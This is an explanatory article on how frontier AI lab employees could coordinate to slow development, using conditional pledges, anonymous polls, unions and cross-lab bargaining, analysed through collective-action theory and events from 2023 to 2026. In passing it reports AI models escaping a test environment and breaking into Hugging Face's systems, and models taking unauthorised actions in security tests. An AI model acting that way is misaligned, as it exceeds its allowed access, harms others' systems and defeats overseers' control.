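# Anonymous pledges and polls for AI lab employees: how staff could coordinate on slowing development

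## Why would AI lab employees need a way to coordinate?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a work stoppage by researchers, also includes Meta AI, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Many employees of these companies believe that what they are building could do enormous harm, and some say so under their own names. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026, while employed there, he wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

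Proposals for helping AI lab employees coordinate centre on two tools. A delay pledge is a promise by employees to stop, postpone or refuse work that makes AI models more capable, for a stated time. A conditional pledge binds only if a stated number of other people, called the trigger, make it too. A workforce risk poll is a survey of a lab's own staff about the dangers of the work and what should be done about them. Both tools are based on the assumption that staff would act differently together from how they act alone. Whether that is right depends on what is holding them back, and there are several possible reasons.

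### Why nobody slows down alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for an international way to limit the speed of AI development (the labs call this "pacing"). The signers said no lab could slow down first because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Part of the pressure is financial. Nolan reported that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at a reported target of more than $1 trillion.

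The other part is fear that a less careful company would win. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, said his former colleagues were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. This reason to keep building gets stronger the more dangerous someone thinks the technology is, because leaving it to a careless rival then looks worse.

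An employee faces a smaller version of the same problem. One researcher who stops takes away a sliver of the lab's effort, and the lab can hand the work to someone else, but the consequences fall entirely on the person who stopped. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* lists lost income, career damage and, for the many researchers at American firms who hold H-1B work visas, a 60-day limit on finding a new sponsor after losing the job. Its author guesses that worried researchers carry on at least partly because they feel powerless alone.

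Solving one of these two problems can worsen the other. A pledge confined to one lab might make its employees less isolated but weaken the lab's own position, since its rivals would continue development. This is presumably why the proposal's trigger is a minimum number of signers from each frontier lab rather than a combined total.

### Letters, pledges, polls and whistleblowing

People who sign an open letter publicly state an opinion or a demand, but they don't commit to any further action. The letter carries more weight when more people, and more senior people, sign it, but outsiders can't tell whether those who didn't sign disagreed, were busy, or were afraid.

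A workforce risk poll fills that gap if enough people answer, because it also counts employees who aren't worried. Answering doesn't commit anyone to anything.

Whistleblowing differs from both. It means disclosing suspected danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, an outside body or the public, and one person can do it. Its force depends on what that person knows, not on how many colleagues agree. It suits cases like a concealed test result, but it is poorly suited to the complaint that the whole industry is moving too fast, since nobody is concealing that.

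*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge in which each signer agrees to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab sign. The author leaves both numbers open. "Walking away" could mean taking holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or turning up and refusing to do anything except safety work. The author argues that even if the pledge never took effect, the number of signers would be more informative than a letter, because each of them had offered to make a sacrifice. That seems right up to a point, though signing a pledge is also easy for someone who never expects to have to act on it.

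### Free riding, exit and voice

The standard account of why groups fail to act on shared interests comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a group will not necessarily work for a result that would benefit them all, even if they are all rational and self-interested. Social scientists had tended to assume that they would. Olson's explanation was free riding, which means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, one person's contribution will not make an inadequate supply of the good adequate, and if the supply is already adequate, that person can benefit without contributing.

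In this case, the shared good is a slower pace of AI development. If too few colleagues stop work, one more researcher stopping makes no difference. If enough stop, a researcher who keeps working gets the same extra months for safety research and lawmaking as everyone else, and keeps her salary.

Olson thought a large group would act only if there was coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute, even when its members agreed unanimously on the aim and the means. He concluded that labour unions in most circumstances cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership. On his account, a poll in which every researcher at a lab favoured a slowdown would not by itself produce one. A voluntary pledge provides neither coercion nor a separate reward.

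It is unclear how well Olson's argument fits AI researchers. He exempted small groups, where he expected some voluntary action, though less than would be best for the members. The group of people whose absence would seriously hurt a lab may be fairly small. He was also writing about people who pursue their own economic interests. In a footnote he conceded that the theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic or religious groups, and someone who would give up pay to lower the risk of human extinction is more like a donor than a cartel member. Olson granted that altruists might act together but thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. Public resignations over safety, which Nolan describes as not uncommon in the industry, suggest that it has at least some practical importance among lab staff.

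In *Exit and voice*, the economist Albert Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. He noted that a person can use both, as Coxon did when he resigned and posted his reasons. Both are weak when one employee acts alone. Resigning removes only one worker, along with that worker's voice inside the company, and a single person's objections are easy to ignore. A delay pledge combines exit and voice. Participants announce in advance a collective, temporary exit from one kind of work, and the prospect of that exit is meant to give the company a reason to listen to them.

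### Two situations that look alike

Free riding is one way for a group to get stuck, and there is another that looks the same from outside. In both, everyone keeps working while saying they would prefer the whole industry to slow down.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that Olson's logic has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. In an assurance game, each person prefers to cooperate if enough others do. The table ranks four outcomes for one employee from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

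| | Enough others stop | Too few others stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: she keeps working | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: she stops | 3 | 1 |
| Assurance game: she keeps working | 3 | 2 |
| Assurance game: she stops | 4 | 1 |

In both games, the employee's worst outcome is to stop alone, and she prefers a general stop to a general race. The games differ only in the first column, where the others have stopped. She then does better to keep working in the prisoner's dilemma, but to stop too in the assurance game. Because she wants to do whatever the others are doing in the assurance game, both a general stop and a general race are stable, and the group may keep racing merely because nobody is confident that the rest will stop.

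A conditional pledge supplies that confidence. It lets her commit to stopping without any risk of stopping alone, and if her preferences are those of the assurance game, she has no reason to back out when the trigger is met. The pledge does very little for someone in a prisoner's dilemma. She would rather not sign if the trigger looks likely to be met without her, and if she has signed, she does better to break her word once the pledge takes effect. An enforceable contract with a penalty for defectors could change this, but only by changing her payoffs, and *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* includes no penalty. It does provide for publishing the signers' real names once the trigger is met, which puts their reputations at stake. That might keep someone who is wavering to her pledge, but probably not someone who wants to be at work while everyone else is out.

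Lab employees may not face the same dilemma as their employers. Axios called the labs' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and for the companies this may well be correct, since a lab that kept racing while its rivals paused could take the market. But an employee gains much less than the shareholders do from her lab's lead, unless she holds a great deal of stock. Stopping also becomes less risky for her as others join, because a company can dismiss one absentee far more easily than half a team. And some people feel bound to do their share once others are doing theirs, which is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where people prefer to stop as long as others do.

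Some staff will be in neither game because they think AI development is good and would regard a general stop as a loss. How many staff fall into each group is an empirical question. Polling them on whether they would stop if a given number of colleagues did could help answer it. The more usual poll question, how likely they think a catastrophe is, would not settle it, because two people who give the same probability can rank the outcomes differently.

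### A hundred people in a square

How many others count as "enough" also varies from person to person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the person starts to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining. Granovetter applied the model to strikes, among other things. Because it is risky to be one of only a handful of strikers, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. A researcher whose visa depends on her employer is in much the same position as a teacher without tenure.

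His main example is a potential riot in which 100 people are milling around in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with a single rioter because nobody else will join with only one companion.

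If F(x) is the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) is the share already acting at time t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The process stops at the first point where F(r) = r, which is 100 percent in the first crowd and 1 percent in the second.

Granovetter warned that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does. If one researcher resigns and a thousand stay, an outsider cannot tell whether the thousand are content or whether many of them would resign if one more colleague did. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a starker case, a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did. Its members are far more willing to act than the average member of Granovetter's crowd, but nothing happens because nobody will act first.

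A conditional pledge avoids both failures because people no longer have to act in sequence. If the altered crowd were offered a pledge with a trigger of three, the person with threshold 0 could sign, and so could the two with threshold 2, since each would have two others acting with them. Those three would be enough to bring in the person with threshold 3, and the rest would follow as in the original story. In Macy and Evtushenko's group, a trigger of two would be enough. No trigger would bring in people who would not join under any circumstances, to whom Granovetter assigned a threshold of 100 percent.

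The outcome in the example is so sensitive to small changes partly because the example assumes that people apply their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people occasionally made errors, joining a little early or hanging back, and most of the unpredictability vanished. In groups with too few people willing to start, chance alone sometimes triggered collective action, and these effects became stronger as the group grew. All of this is theory and simulation. It shows that a workforce could be close to acting while looking settled, but it isn't evidence that any lab's workforce is in that position.

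### What colleagues do not tell each other

People respond to what they can see of others' intentions, which others may be hiding. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) treats a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. In its model, people deciding what to say in public weigh their reputation, which improves with the size of the side they join, against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is negligible, which is also Olson's point. As the opposition appears to grow, people with milder private objections switch to it, and each switch makes it appear larger.

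A government that most people dislike can therefore look stable until a minor event starts the process. Kuran's main example is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he made the same argument about Eastern Europe, where citizens' silence had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

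The comparison with AI labs is loose, since lab employees are mostly well-paid people in free countries, and Hubinger and Marks published their fears while still employed. Yet some staff do withhold their names. On July 28, 267 of the 1,134 signers of the Pacing the Frontier petition were anonymous, according to a copy of the list captured by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. They were anonymous even though OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters. They may have feared their managers or strangers on the internet, or they may have had no particular fear.

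Lab staff probably conceal their willingness to stop work over their fear of AI more than the fear itself, because that willingness is much more awkward to mention to a manager. An anonymous poll, which comes close to Kuran's secret ballot, could reveal it. The poll would change people's estimates of how many colleagues would join them, without lowering anyone's threshold for joining. Those estimates could fall as well as rise, since a poll might show that most staff don't want to stop at all.

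### Why worried staff stay

The argument so far applies to worried employees who would like to stop but are prevented by their situation. Others have different reasons for staying, and *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Eth, 2023) lists seven. A researcher may think that her specific work is not risky; that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people at all tasks) is inevitable and will go better if she is involved; or that AGI is far enough away for work to continue for now. She may be committed to science for its own sake, or believe that the benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction, or that AI lowers the total risk by reducing other dangers. A few think AGI is worth having even if it does cause extinction.

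Coordination most directly addresses the fear of being replaced, a reason that is only implicit in that list. In a reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an essay urging lab staff to quit, one commenter advised them to stay despite putting the chance of AI killing everyone at over 50 percent. The commenter argued that whoever took the job would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger, so staff should remain until many lab workers pressed for a pause together. This is very nearly a threshold in Granovetter's sense, because the argument for staying lapses once many others act. If a large part of a research staff stopped at once, the company could not quickly replace them, since experienced researchers are not interchangeable and new ones take time to become useful. A rival company could still continue the work, though, and only a pledge that also covers the rivals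 would address that worry.

The belief in inevitability is partly a belief about what everyone else will do, so visible commitments from other labs could weaken it. They could not refute it, because stopping for some months only delays a technology. Keeping influence inside the company is a good reason not to quit, but a weaker reason not to join a temporary stop, since people return to their jobs afterwards if the employer lets them. Coordination does less to address financial motives. In a write-up of an interview about what AI researchers believe, Qureshi mentions that their motives include a desire to secure their own future against a possible "permanent underclass". Acting together makes dismissal less likely, but each person who goes three months without pay loses the same amount however many colleagues take part.

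Coordination can't address the remaining reasons. Some researchers think their work is harmless. That is a question of fact, and they may be right. A pledge against capability work would require nothing of someone who does only safety research, and if most signers were in that position, the pledge could take effect and stop very little. Others think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, so they don't want their colleagues to stop. The software engineer and commentator Goedecke explains the reasoning behind this view, which is that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it.

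People can hold reasons of both sorts, and may offer the more respectable one when asked. A conditional pledge would be an uncomfortable test of whether the reason they give is the main one. If a researcher says she stays only because others would carry on without her, she should have no objection to a promise that binds her only when the others stop too. If she still declines to sign, she has another reason for declining, perhaps her salary or doubt that her name would stay secret.

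## What have AI lab employees done together so far?

AI lab employees have threatened to leave their company together only once. They won within days, but their demands were unrelated to slowing AI development. Since then, staff have mostly acted together by signing letters, and in 2026 some turned to labour organising.

### The threat that worked

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three days later, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

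The directors had good reason to believe the threat. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a new research unit and told OpenAI's staff that it had jobs there for all of them. Nearly everyone had signed, so the board could not punish the signers without losing most of its staff. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and stood to lose that sale if the company fell apart.

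A delay pledge would lack most of these advantages. The 2023 signers threatened to do the same work for similar pay at another company, whereas someone who stops capability work for three months may go without pay and have no job to return to. If the pledge covered every frontier lab, they also couldn't take a job at a rival lab without breaking it.

The episode shows that employees of a frontier lab can organise almost all of their colleagues in a few days, and that its board may then have to give in. It is poor evidence that staff would do the same for safety, because the board they defeated belonged to a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. However, the directors never cited a safety concern as their reason for dismissing Altman.

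### Letters without a threat

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as The Spokesman-Review reported. They wanted the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, tolerate open criticism from staff, and set up an anonymous channel for safety concerns. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

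Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The signers were a negligible share of the workforce, but they were asking for the freedom to speak, not trying to show strength in numbers. Their letter was therefore closer to whistleblowing than to a pledge.

Three months later, more than 100 current and former employees of leading labs urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so signatories who worked there were publicly contradicting their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

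In February 2026, the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees, most of them at Google, signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to stand with Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. The title alludes to the fear at each company that another would give in first, which is the assurance problem again, but between companies.

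By early May, OpenAI, xAI and Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models, and only Anthropic had refused, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google's agreement covered "any lawful purpose" inside classified networks. More than 600 Google employees signed another letter against that deal.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter about the pace of development, Pacing the Frontier, appeared on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The letter says that labs may soon automate AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It says society may need the option to buy time, and asks the US government to "support an international effort" to build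 the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development across the whole frontier.

Signers of the open letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown, though some plainly want one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and said in an interview for Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause. The signers quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, expressed a wider range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down." His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon become urgent. Another colleague, who posts as @viemccoy, supported pacing but was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know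 whether slowing down would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was.

In akrolsmir's launch-day copy of the list, 24 percent of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. At least one of the 867 named signers was listed under a pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

The number of signatures had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote his post the next day, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). In September, Nolan still gave it as more than 1,300. About 86 percent of the August total was therefore in place at launch. The organisers had evidently gathered most signatures in private, and Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating before it came out.

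According to threshold theories, if many employees had been waiting for enough colleagues to sign, the sudden appearance of more than a thousand names should have brought in a wave of them. Fewer than 200 more people signed in five days. Perhaps the organisers had already reached nearly everyone who was interested, or perhaps people who missed the launch saw little point in adding their names afterwards. Either way, there is no sign here of a large group that was waiting only for others to sign. There might still be such a group for a stronger demand, since this one was mild enough that many people could have signed it at the start.

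The AI researcher Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate what share of each company's staff had signed. The table shows his figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, alongside the counts in akrolsmir's copy of the list.

| Company | Signers in the launch-day copy | Trask's count that evening | LinkedIn headcount | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
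| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

The percentages are rough. LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people write in their profiles and when they last updated them. Trask counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which could count a person twice if the company's name appeared twice in their entry. The Google figure is the least reliable of the three. A headcount of 10,219 is far too low for all of Google and must be meant for DeepMind, but most of the signers list their employer only as Google, and at least one works for its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9 percent.

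A more basic problem is that the headcounts cover all staff, including salespeople and recruiters. A conditional pledge would depend mainly on the people who train models, and these figures don't show how many of them signed. Mowshowitz thought the share among the best-known researchers was much higher than the 4 percent overall. The figures also don't account for how many employees the organisers approached.

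Still, Anthropic's share is about five times Google's, and such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the letter. A pledge that required a minimum number of signers at every frontier lab would never take effect if xAI's staff stayed away from it too.

### The argument over mild wording

Mowshowitz called Pacing the Frontier the most important open letter in years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought it was decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". He went through it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz replied.

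Soares objected first to the opening, in which the signers wrote that a dramatically better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He described experts as arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept the engineers' statement that better commutes were not guaranteed. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the weakest sentence in the letter. Soares had also dismissed the phrase "To realize AI's potential" as a way of assuming that the technology is good. Mowshowitz thought this was too harsh, though he too would have changed the phrase.

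They disagreed more seriously about the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would think of models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while many signers would be thinking of machines that take over the planet. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that he approved of it. He argued that drafters face a trade-off between how much a letter says and who will sign it, and that these drafters had done about as well as anyone could. They had asked for preparation rather than action, talked of "pacing" instead of a pause, and avoided spelling out the full scope of the danger, so someone could sign without holding any particular view of the risks.

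The letter's vague wording was very effective at getting signatures, and Mowshowitz took their number as evidence that support for dealing with the danger was stronger than he had thought. But the vagueness also makes the list less useful to anyone planning a delay pledge. Carroll and @viemccoy both signed, yet they might well respond differently if a colleague asked them to stop work. A letter with Soares's wording would have had fewer signers, but an organiser would have learned more from each signature.

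### When the chief executive signs

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this letter as companies, so employees of either who signed it were agreeing with their employer. Most employee petitions, by contrast, are addressed to the employer or at least embarrass it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter along with several co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

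Her signature is therefore no evidence that she would defy the company, and it may not be evidence that she feels strongly. She risked nothing by signing and might even have won approval. The preference falsification Kuran described can work this way too, with official approval inflating support for a cause instead of hiding it. Anthropic had both the highest share of signers and a chief executive who signed, which fits this reading. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety and presumably attracts worried people, which would produce the same pattern. About nine in ten of its employees did not sign, so any pressure to sign cannot have been very effective.

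On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 Meta employees who signed were at odds with the head of their company, at least in tone. An organiser looking for people willing to take a risk might learn more from their signatures than from the 533 by Anthropic employees.

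The executives' names probably made the letter more persuasive to the US government, whose help the signers wanted. Officials can't as easily dismiss worried staff as a faction when the people who run the companies agree with them. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the executives run these companies and "They could just stop." The signers answer that a lab that stopped alone would only fall behind. That may be true, but a chief executive with no intention of slowing down could say the same. Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep out competitors, though The Next Web describes this as a charge, not a proven motive.

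Companies can also endorse letters readily. According to Willison, OpenAI added its name to a July 24 letter, with 235 company signatories, in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can support both letters consistently, but pacing development would be harder if anyone could build on powerful models.

The letter's effect is unclear. In September, Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern among their staff. The companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests, which would have been reason enough to pause. On August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

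### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the launch-day list, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. About six weeks after the letter came out, he resigned in a post on X that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down.

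One resignation thus seems to have reached far more people than a letter with 1,300 signatures. Coxon had given up his job, and he stated the danger much more bluntly than the letter's drafters had. But Axios judged that his warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed it. Without that support, it would have been easier to treat Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

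Coxon's colleagues were not surprised by what he wrote. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee told a staff group chat, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times published as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". This is a mild version of the gap between private and public opinion that Kuran described, except that these employees already knew what their colleagues thought and only outsiders did not.

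In the same week, Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Both had already signed Pacing the Frontier under their own names in July, so Coxon's resignation did not change their minds, though it may have made them more willing to go beyond the letter's careful language.

The Irish Times reports that employees at four companies organised in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It's unclear how much of this was due to Coxon, because both companies had endorsed pacing in July and the Hugging Face attack had been alarming their staff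 for weeks before he left. The executives, like their employees, were still waiting for one another. Altman's offer depended on what other labs did, and two people told the newspaper that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

By September, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Staff at Google DeepMind in London had run out of patience with petitions some months earlier. One software developer there told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that hundreds of employees had signed each of two petitions about military work, that management had ignored both, and that questions at company meetings had produced only "non-answers".

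In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition, which would give the union the right to negotiate with Google on behalf of staff. Only people who had already joined the union took part, so the result doesn't show how many of their colleagues wanted a union. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) made the vote sound like a decision by the whole UK workforce.

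The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff at its London office. The workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. In February 2025, Google had quietly removed from its website a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and the workers wanted it restored. They also demanded an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

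None of this concerns the pace of AI development, but the tactics are more relevant. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes staff considering "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Such a strike is very close to a delay pledge in which people turn up but refuse capability work. But the strikers would be using the delay to win something else, and would presumably go back to improving Gemini once Google gave in.

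On May 20, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented this as progress, calling the talks a historic first. As of December 1, DeepMind's London staff had not yet voted but were due to do so soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), an article sympathetic to the union. The vote covers about 1,200 employees, and the union will represent all of them if more vote yes than no. The organisers hope that over half the office will take part.

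Other union efforts at Google in Britain are easy to confuse with this one. In November, the Prospect union won the right to meet Google staff in their offices and encourage them to join (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, and it does not give Prospect the right to bargain for them. The CWU and Unite had also brought an earlier case over Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on recognition disputes and published its decisions in *CAC Outcome* (2025). In May 2026, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

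Winning the vote might not get the organisers what they want. DeepMind's management argues that staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* fits that narrower scope, asking employees to support collective bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". In the petition, the unions also promise not to give Google any details of signatories. They need to prove majority support to the arbitration committee, but can do that without showing the employer who the supporters are.

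Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive, also put pressure on DeepMind outside formal bargaining. She resigned over military contracts that, she said, lacked adequate human oversight. When she left, she published her employment contract, which barred staff from ever sharing negative opinions of the company. DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively, according to Steinhorn. Employees also think the bad publicity made management more cautious about fighting the union. A Google research engineer of the same name appears on the Pacing the Frontier list, so she probably tried a petition, a union and a resignation within a single year.

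### Organising across companies

A union at one lab does not address the fear that a rival will keep developing AI. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff may be an attempt to organise more widely. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media the week Coxon resigned. She wrote that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The Irish Times reported that the coalition began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments".

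Little else about the Coalition is public. The report does not give the number of members, name anyone who still works at a lab, or describe how the group makes decisions. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, adds only that the Coalition is already supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more. Neither source mentions a pledge, a poll, or a demand that a company has accepted. Secrecy would make sense for a group whose members might lose their jobs, but it prevents outsiders from knowing even roughly how many people the Coalition represents.

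In his essay, Alexander calls on staff to go further and set up their own organisations at each lab. These would not have to be officially recognised unions, and he suggests a name like "OpenAI Research Council" if "union" sounds too hostile. He thinks a small group could have great influence because top researchers are hard to replace. If a dozen of them threatened to walk out, he argues, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. This is a guess, and the one clear success so far, at OpenAI in 2023, took more than 700 people, each of whom had a job waiting.

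He suggests that staff could demand that companies keep the promises they made in September, for example by setting a date by which independent evaluators will have the same access as employees. They could also ask how their company allocates its computing power, and request the information needed to measure how fast AI is speeding up AI research. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, he wants organisations that would make it harder to fire people on false pretences. He thinks automation of AI research could be a popular first issue, since it threatens researchers' own jobs and might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction.

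Some of this is meant to appeal to employees who trust their managers. Outsiders struggle to believe a company's promise to be careful when nobody inside can enforce it. Alexander argues that if staff had an organisation that would investigate broken promises and protest against them, sincere executives would find it easier to convince people.

His most ambitious idea is for these organisations to bargain with one another. Suppose OpenAI's managers told researchers to switch to a looped transformer, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Alexander describes this design as harder to monitor. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The OpenAI group then asks the Anthropic group whether its members would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that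 the other will get ahead.

This is a conditional pledge between organisations instead of individuals. Each group needs an answer from only one other group rather than from thousands of strangers, and refusing to build one design is a much smaller commitment than stopping all capability work. Employees are also well placed to notice if their own company goes ahead in secret. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, and that his example may be on the edge of what the law allows. He hopes that the rest of the industry or a government could copy such a deal, and that in an extreme case two staff organisations could negotiate the beginnings of a pause.

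Alexander also writes that staff have little time, because AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027 and they may never again have as much leverage as they do now. For the same reason, the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want a union in place before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

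## What happened when technology workers and scientists organised before?

Technology workers won several disputes with their employers between 2016 and 2019, mostly at Google. Since then they have won less and faced harsher consequences for trying. None of these campaigns tried to slow a whole field of research. Biologists have done that twice, though in circumstances quite unlike those of the AI labs.

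### A pledge nobody had to keep

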